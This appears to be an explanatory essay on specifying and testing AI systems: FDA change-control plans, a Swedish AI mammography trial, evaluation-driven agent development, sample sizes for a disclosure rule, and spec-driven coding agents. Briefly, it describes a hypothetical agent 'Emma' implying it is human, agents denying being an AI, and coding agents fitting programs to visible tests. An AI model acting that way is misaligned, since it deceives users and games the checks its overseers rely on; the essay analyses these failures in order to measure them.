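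A detail missing from a public summary may still be in the confidential plan, and FDA lets companies withhold trade secrets, but trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a non-inferiority margin. FDA's summary for Fibresolve requires "non-inferior" performance without giving the margin, so a doctor has to find Imvaria's paper to learn that it is 10 points. FDA already recommends that summaries include performance requirements. It seems reasonable to go further, as the radiology review proposes, and make standard disclosure, including of monitoring, a condition of authorising a plan.

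### The Swedish mammography trial

A plan like Fibresolve's can stop a device from getting worse, but it can't show that patients benefit. The strongest evidence on patient benefit from medical AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

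The software, Transpara, estimated each woman's risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, two read the high-risk ones, and the software also supported their decisions. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Because the new procedure removed a human check from most mammograms, the researchers first had to find out whether more cancers would be missed.

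The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that found nothing and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
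| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What the 20 per cent margin allowed

The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Because this range includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. But its main aim was to show non-inferiority with a margin of 20 per cent, which required the whole range to lie below 1.20. AI-supported reading narrowly met this requirement.

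The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By the standard calculation, two more in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, above the trial's margin of 1.20. If each group had had 93, the limit would have been about 1.33. AI would then have failed the test despite doing as well as double reading, because the trial had too few interval cancers to rule out a 20 per cent increase. If AI really reduces interval cancers by 12 per cent, researchers would need a much larger trial, with about 580,000 women in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction.

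The margin is also an ethical decision. A 20 per cent increase would have meant about 19 more women in the AI group finding out between screenings that they had cancer. Someone had to accept a risk approaching this in return for less work for radiologists, who are scarce in many countries. But the researchers did set a limit, which Amsterdam's welfare pilot apparently lacked.

### Detection, interval cancers and survival

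The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant and looks more impressive than the change in interval cancers. But sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, whether or not they would have harmed anyone. Approximate numbers for each group can be calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
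|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap. Radiologists would probably have found many of the other extra cancers at the next screening, a year or two later. Some might never have caused trouble, and those women would have had treatment they didn't need. If AI's only effect had been to find those 11 interval cancers at screening, sensitivity would have risen by less than half as much as reported, to about 77 per cent.

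An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel interprets as a sign of clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but a tumour that would never have caused harm can also be small and confined to the breast. The next round of screening would provide better evidence, because if AI mostly finds cancers early, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

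The number of interval cancers is closer to an outcome because software can't improve it by flagging harmless tumours. These cancers went undetected at screening, and many have had longer to grow. In the AI group, fewer of them were over two centimetres or had spread locally (38 against 48), and fewer were of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although the researchers reported these differences only descriptively. The number of interval cancers also depends on more than how well radiologists read mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69 per cent of cases, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight.

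In medical research, a "surrogate outcome" is a proxy for a final outcome, such as survival or quality of life. Detection and interval cancers are both surrogates for survival. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, so it is reasonable to hope that better screening would reduce them further. But that evidence is about screening in general, and the extra cancers that AI finds may be less dangerous than those radiologists already find. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* therefore overstated the evidence when it reported that AI had been shown for the first time to improve patients' outcomes.

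There is a good practical reason to use surrogate outcomes. Suppose that one woman in 1,000 dies of breast cancer within ten years of a screening, and that AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A trial would need about 1.5 million women in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a compromise from another trial, whose main outcome combines interval cancers with invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Together these are more common than interval cancers alone, so the trial can be smaller, and they bear directly on treatment.

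### A limit, a test of benefit and a rule for changes

CSIRO recommended integrating requirement-driven and outcome-driven development but gave no steps for doing so. Fibresolve and the Swedish trial supply most of these steps, though neither has all of them.

| | Fibresolve | AI-supported mammography |
|---|---|---|
| What may not get worse | Sensitivity and specificity, by 10 points or more | Interval cancers, by 20 per cent or more |
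| Evidence of benefit | "Small probable benefit" in old scans | Less reading work and more cancers found, in a large trial |
| How the software may change | Three kinds of change that FDA approved in advance | Transpara 2.1.0 has no authorised change control plan |

A maker of screening software could combine the two. It would agree with the regulator and with women who attend screening on the largest acceptable rise in interval cancers, then run a trial to see whether the software stays within that limit and benefits the women screened. The mammograms from the trial would become the test set for later versions, with particular weight on those of women who developed interval cancers. Under an authorised plan, engineers could then try any architecture or training data, provided the new version missed no more of these cancers than the limit allowed. Clinics would continue to count interval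 cancers after release.

The specification in this arrangement limits harm but lets the developer choose the solution. Online companies use guardrail metrics in a similar way, but here the company can't relax the limit without going back to the regulator. The specification also makes part of the well-being principle precise. "Benefit individuals" becomes a claim about how many women learn too late that they have cancer, which the trial can contradict.

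### Trials that take longer than the software lasts

The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its full results appeared in January 2026. The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.2 in August 2022, while enrolment was still under way, and version 2.1.0 in November 2024. A clinic that buys the software now will probably get a later version than the one in the trial, so critics can fairly question whether the trial's results apply to it.

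Researchers can get some results without waiting five years. *Augmentation or erosion* reports the trial's first analysis, which covered 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. These results came before the slower measure and were enough to show that detection had not collapsed and that it was safe to continue.

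Testing a new version on stored mammograms takes days rather than the years needed for a trial. This is a good way to catch a version that has become worse at reading images, but it can't show how radiologists will respond. If they trust a better program more and look less carefully, sensitivity could fall in the clinic even as it rises on the test set. A change in who reads the mammogram, such as removing the radiologist from low-risk cases, should therefore need a new trial, but retraining on more data usually shouldn't.

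The ordinary route is also less of an obstacle than supporters of change control plans sometimes suggest. 510k Database's *K241831 Transpara (2.1.0)* shows that Transpara's maker obtained seven FDA clearances between 2018 and 2024, the latest of which took 153 days. A company that releases one major version a year can work with that timeline, which may be one reason so few have adopted a change control plan.

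### Weak follow-up after approval

*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) quotes a paper by FDA leaders who thought it increasingly evident that AI "should be monitored in the environment" where people use it. FDA's 2025 draft guidance, described in *From Bench to Bedside*, discusses monitoring plans to detect changes in the data a device receives.

The record on studies after approval is less encouraging. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists 21 active orders and marks 12 as delayed, including two for software that helps set insulin doses. Most of the 21 orders concern other kinds of device, such as endoscopes and joint implants, so the list is weak evidence about AI in particular. Fibresolve is not on it, so it doesn't show whether Imvaria has finished its study. But if FDA authorises a product on uncertain evidence because a later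 study will settle the matter, a delay prolongs the uncertainty for patients. Companies would have a stronger reason to finish if the authorisation expired when they failed to deliver the study on time.

Monitoring is hard even for a conscientious clinic. At the Swedish rate, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year with double reading would expect about 35 interval cancers. A rise of 20 per cent would add seven, but the number would often vary by about six from year to year by chance. The clinic would also have to wait up to two years to count them. Clinics would need to pool their figures, ideally through a national cancer register that also records which version of the software read each mammogram.

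Some measures respond faster. A clinic can see within weeks if the software starts rating many more women as high-risk, or if radiologists call back far more women than usual. These changes don't show whether women are worse off, but either could be a reason to investigate. A change control plan could, for example, require a clinic to return to double reading if the share of women it calls back changes by more than a quarter for two months in a row, and to continue until the maker has found the cause.

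## AI agents developed through repeated evaluation

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web search or a company database. It may take different steps each time it receives the same request, so it is harder to test than a mammography program, whose maker can run each new version on the same stored images. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, propose a four-step process in which evaluation guides an agent's development from the first plan into daily use. Two members of this CSIRO team also worked on CSIRO's earlier pattern for integrating requirement-driven and outcome-driven development, which had no steps.

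The team began by reviewing 134 academic sources and 27 tools and industry sources. In 93 per cent of the academic sources, evaluation took place only before release. The results were used to improve an agent in 29 per cent of the academic sources and 81 per cent of the industry sources. The difference partly reflects what academics publish, since a researcher who writes a benchmark usually has no product to improve.

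### Four steps and three layers

A team starts with an evaluation plan. The team gathers information on what users want, what laws and ethical guidelines require, and how the agent works. It then ranks possible failures by how much harm they would do, how sensitive the field is, and how much risk stakeholders would tolerate. A medical agent would get stricter criteria than one that drafts emails.

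Next, the team writes test cases. Public benchmarks supply a baseline, experts in the field contribute difficult cases, and a language model can generate rare ones.

In the third step, the team evaluates the agent both before release and in use. The team examines the agent's final answers and its intermediate work, such as the documents it retrieved, because an answer can be correct even when a step was faulty. Automated graders handle routine cases and pass ambiguous or high-risk ones to people.

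Finally, the team acts on the results. The agent can make some changes while running, such as switching to another tool after repeated errors. Larger changes, such as a new safeguard or a different language model, require redevelopment. The team turns failures into new test cases and updates its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. It also revises its definition of acceptable behaviour, whereas an ordinary A/B test changes the product but not the target.

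Xia and colleagues add a reference architecture, a general blueprint of the components such a system needs. Its supply chain layer contains the plans, the data, the model and a store of test cases and results. The agent layer contains the working agent, with its memory, tools and safeguards. The operation layer logs what the agent does, evaluates it and sends the results back to the developers and the agent.

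### What the tax assistant tested

The researchers applied the process to an assistant for Australian tax professionals, which retrieves passages from the tax office's documents and drafts advice. Tax professionals and tax office representatives helped with the test cases. Based on the evaluation, the developers fixed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, and tightened the safeguards against leaking sensitive or outdated information.

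The plan named Australia's AI ethics principles among its governance requirements. Its main objectives were accurate retrieval, good answers, speed and data privacy. These cover parts of the reliability and privacy principles, but none covers well-being.

The researchers worked on the project mainly before release and tried the monitoring tools only in simulated use, so the part of the process that differs most from ordinary testing remains untested. They also report no scores from before and after the changes and no comparison with another way of working.

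They assessed the architecture on paper, by comparing it with two earlier architectures, which some of them had helped to design, and arguing point by point that it supports the qualities listed in ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality. This can reveal a missing component, but it can't show whether teams that use the architecture build better agents. The process also leaves each team to choose sample sizes and thresholds, although a test result means little without them.

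### How many trials a disclosure rule needs

A team could turn Australia's transparency principle into a requirement that the agent say it is an AI whenever a user sincerely asks. The team could publish this requirement in a document on model behaviour, like OpenAI's, but it isn't verifiable until the team defines "sincerely" and decides how to test "whenever". The table gives an invented acceptance criterion.

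| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user wants to know whether a person or a machine is replying. Questions inside a game or story that the user set up don't count. Two people who read the conversation must agree. |
| Pass | The next reply states clearly that the agent is an AI, and no later reply contradicts it. |
| Conditions | 299 conversations with different users, drawn at random from those in a pilot that contain the trigger |
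| Threshold | No failures |

No number of trials can prove that an agent never fails, so the team has to settle for a limit, in this case a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the agent fails with probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the team needs enough trials that an agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent would get through them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

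0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 trials. To allow one failure, it needs 473, and it must choose that number before seeing any results.

Even a good agent that fails only once in 1,000 conversations has a 26 per cent chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 299. The team may then want to run the test again. If it runs the test up to ten times and reports only a success, an agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of passing.

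The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the team writes 30 conversations and runs each one ten times. If the agent's reply depends almost entirely on the wording, these 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 would, and 30 would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

### Users outside the test, and failures in use

The result holds only for users like those in the test. Suppose everyone in the pilot typed in English, and the agent fails such users 0.1 per cent of the time. After release, a tenth of the people who ask do so in other languages, and the agent fails them 20 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.1 per cent, more than twice the limit. Testing more English speakers would not have revealed this. The team would have to release the agent only in the languages it has tested, or test each language separately, which would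 take almost 1,500 trials for five languages. The same problem arises if a company instructs the agent to use a human name and stay in character, and the pilot did not test it with such instructions.

Some failures in use reveal a defect in the agent. If it tells a Portuguese speaker that it is human, the requirement does not need to change, but the developers have to fix the agent and add the conversation to the tests.

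In other cases, the specification is at fault. Suppose a user thanks the agent, "Emma", and remarks that she must be tired after a night shift, and the agent replies that it is used to late hours. The agent met the requirement because the user didn't ask whether Emma was a person, but the user now has more reason to believe that she is. The team could extend the rule to cover users who show that they believe this, then write new grader instructions and tests.

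The team should keep its collection of past failures separate from its random sample. A new version should handle every past failure correctly, but a perfect score on cases the developers have already fixed doesn't show how often the version fails elsewhere. The team needs fresh conversations to measure that rate. If one conversation in 200 contains a sincere question, the team would have to search about 60,000 conversations to find 299.

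A changed agent may also need a new test. A plan like those the FDA approves for medical devices could specify in advance which changes require one. The need to retest is a problem for the process Xia and colleagues describe, because an agent that adjusts itself in use may soon differ from the version that passed. They warn that too many adjustments can make an agent unstable, but they set no limit.

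### Release gates on Amazon's platform

In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) later applied the process to six human resources agents on Amazon's agent platform and specified some of the missing thresholds. A registry lists each agent's status, which depends on its test results. To gain approval, an agent must score at least 0.90 for correctness and give harmful replies less than 5 per cent of the time, among other conditions. A person also has to agree before the agent goes into full use. The system retests any agent whose last evaluation is more than seven days old, and a failure leads to demotion.

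Agents built on Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, above the minimum of 0.70, but only 0.22 in longer conversations, so Kang and Wang held them back from full use.

But they had only 15 single questions and nine longer conversations, all with made-up data. Even if an agent gave no harmful replies in 24 trials, its true rate of harmful replies could plausibly be almost 12 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 trials without a failure. In the initial evaluation, which used five prompts per agent, one agent scored 0.80 for correctness and still passed. Kang and Wang describe the project as a check of the architecture and leave formal statistical testing for later. They also simulated the demotion, so there is still no evidence of what happens in real use.

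### When AI writes software from a specification

Coding agents are another reason for the renewed interest in specifications. In specification-driven development, people write down what the software should do, often with an AI's help, and a coding agent writes the program from that document. The alternative, which many developers call vibe coding, is to describe what they want in a chat and keep adjusting the result. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public software projects, almost all added since the start of 2025.

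A specification can be short. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code build a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same document. Some developers treat the specification as the master copy. In a related method, *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, when the software is wrong, developers must correct the written prompt before the code.

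Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that more capable AI makes good specifications more important. AI makes it easier to write code, but somebody still has to understand the problem and decide what the software should do. A human programmer who notices a contradiction can ask about it, whereas an AI system may choose one interpretation and build it into the code, tests and documentation within minutes.

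This is convincing as a claim about which mistakes remain. If better models cut a project's coding mistakes from 15 to one while its five specification mistakes remain, specification mistakes rise from a quarter of the total to five-sixths. But a better model may also be better at noticing gaps in a specification and asking about them, so it doesn't necessarily need a better one. Some of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied valued such questions. Sirqueira and Faciroli ran no experiment, and the studies they cite don't test whether the need for good specifications grows with a model's ability.

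Sirqueira and Faciroli's most useful idea is specification overfitting, in which software closely follows the written specification but fails to solve the wider problem. The agent Emma is an example. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the program satisfies the specification, S, but doesn't bring about the desired state of the world, R. Sirqueira and Faciroli also warn of specification debt, the build-up of incomplete or inconsistent specifications that make later changes harder.

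Researchers can measure a problem similar to specification overfitting. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. It then runs hidden tests that combine the features as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates shows how far an agent has fitted its program to the visible tests. But the hidden tests come from the same specification, so they can't reveal needs that the specification omits.

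### Specification first or step by step

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 tasks that involved extending existing software. The agents received the requirements in three ways, but the final requirements and tests were the same in every condition.

| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra (the best model) |
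|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

All 12 models did better when they worked in stages, and better still when they also received failure reports. However, the agents that worked in stages also got more turns. The failure reports drew on the same kind of checks that decided the final score, and adding them raised token use by 47 per cent. The researchers had also written every requirement beforehand, so the staged agents were still working to a specification, which they received in parts. The experiment supports giving an agent one part at a time, but it doesn't show that a team can do without a specification.

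The tasks themselves provide a better argument for iteration, because 85 of the 147 groups of requirements that came after the first stage depended on something the user had not yet said or discovered. In a real project, nobody could have written those at the start. But iteration also carries a risk, since 11 per cent of the requirements met at one stage failed a later check. A team that adds features to an agent therefore has to keep testing it against the old ethical requirements.

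Another comparison favours specifications. *CodeSpec* (2026) describes a coding agent that works from executable specifications, which a computer can run as checks. On 200 tasks, its programs passed 49.9 per cent of the tests, against 41.1 per cent for Claude Code with the same underlying model. It cost 16 cents per task, compared with 10 cents for Claude Code. It fully completed 28 tasks, against 23 for Claude Code, a difference that chance could easily explain. *SpecFirst* (2026) suggests why a specification might help. Agents that start coding straight away tend to treat the task as finished too early, while those with a specification write programs that are 7 to 29 per cent larger. A larger program isn't necessarily better, but an agent with a list of requirements can check for anything it has left out.

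The benefit of writing a specification may come from thinking ahead rather than from the document itself. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* compared three ways of prompting two strong models on simple tasks. The models succeeded 59 per cent of the time when they wrote code directly, 92 per cent when they wrote a specification first, and 95 per cent when they reasoned about difficult cases without writing a specification. On a harder banking task, writing the specification in a separate step raised a weak model's pass rate by about 21 percentage points and a strong model's by about two. This counts against the broad version of the paradox, although the sample was tiny and the separate step gave the model a second attempt.

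The same engineer asked five reviewers to look for faults in AI-written banking software, with and without a specification. They found about half the faults either way. With the specification, they took 48 minutes instead of 27, but they tied 81 per cent of their findings to a particular requirement. Without it, they had no requirements to cite and often couldn't tell whether the software's behaviour was intended. An ethics reviewer would have the same difficulty with an agent that had no written rule on disclosure.

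Someone also has to turn the specification into tests, which coding agents can't yet do reliably. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents on 291 tasks. On 45 to 63 per cent of the tasks, their checks both caught a program that broke the specification and accepted those that followed it. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, and every test may still pass.

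### The case for building a prototype first

Critics of specification-driven development argue that the effort it saves matters less when agents write the code. Early specifications were worth writing when code took a lot of work to produce, because they prevented mistakes that would have meant redoing it. If an agent can build a working version in minutes, a team can try it, discard it and build another.

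Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) makes this case with a timed comparison. A developer removed a feature from a hobby app and rebuilt it with Spec Kit, a popular tool for specification-driven development. This took about six and a half hours, mostly spent reviewing documents, and the first version had an obvious bug. Rebuilding the feature with short prompts and frequent checks took 32 minutes. Even excluding two hours of review that the developer thought might have been unnecessary, Spec Kit took about eight times as long. But the comparison covered only one developer and one app, and the developer had built the feature before and so had little to learn from writing a specification.

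The interviews by Agarwal and colleagues are more favourable to specifications. Most of the 21 participants found that agents worked more reliably with specifications, although they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Eight had built tools for the method. Many skipped specifications for small tasks, and some built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. One team reported on Reddit that specification-driven work used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that it couldn't prove the code was better.

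The critics are probably right about features that users can judge by trying them. A prototype is much less useful for finding rare failures. An agent that denies being an AI in one conversation out of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no such failure in a demonstration with ten sincere questions. A team can put off much of its specification until people have tried a prototype, but it should write the disclosure rule and its threshold before the acceptance test.
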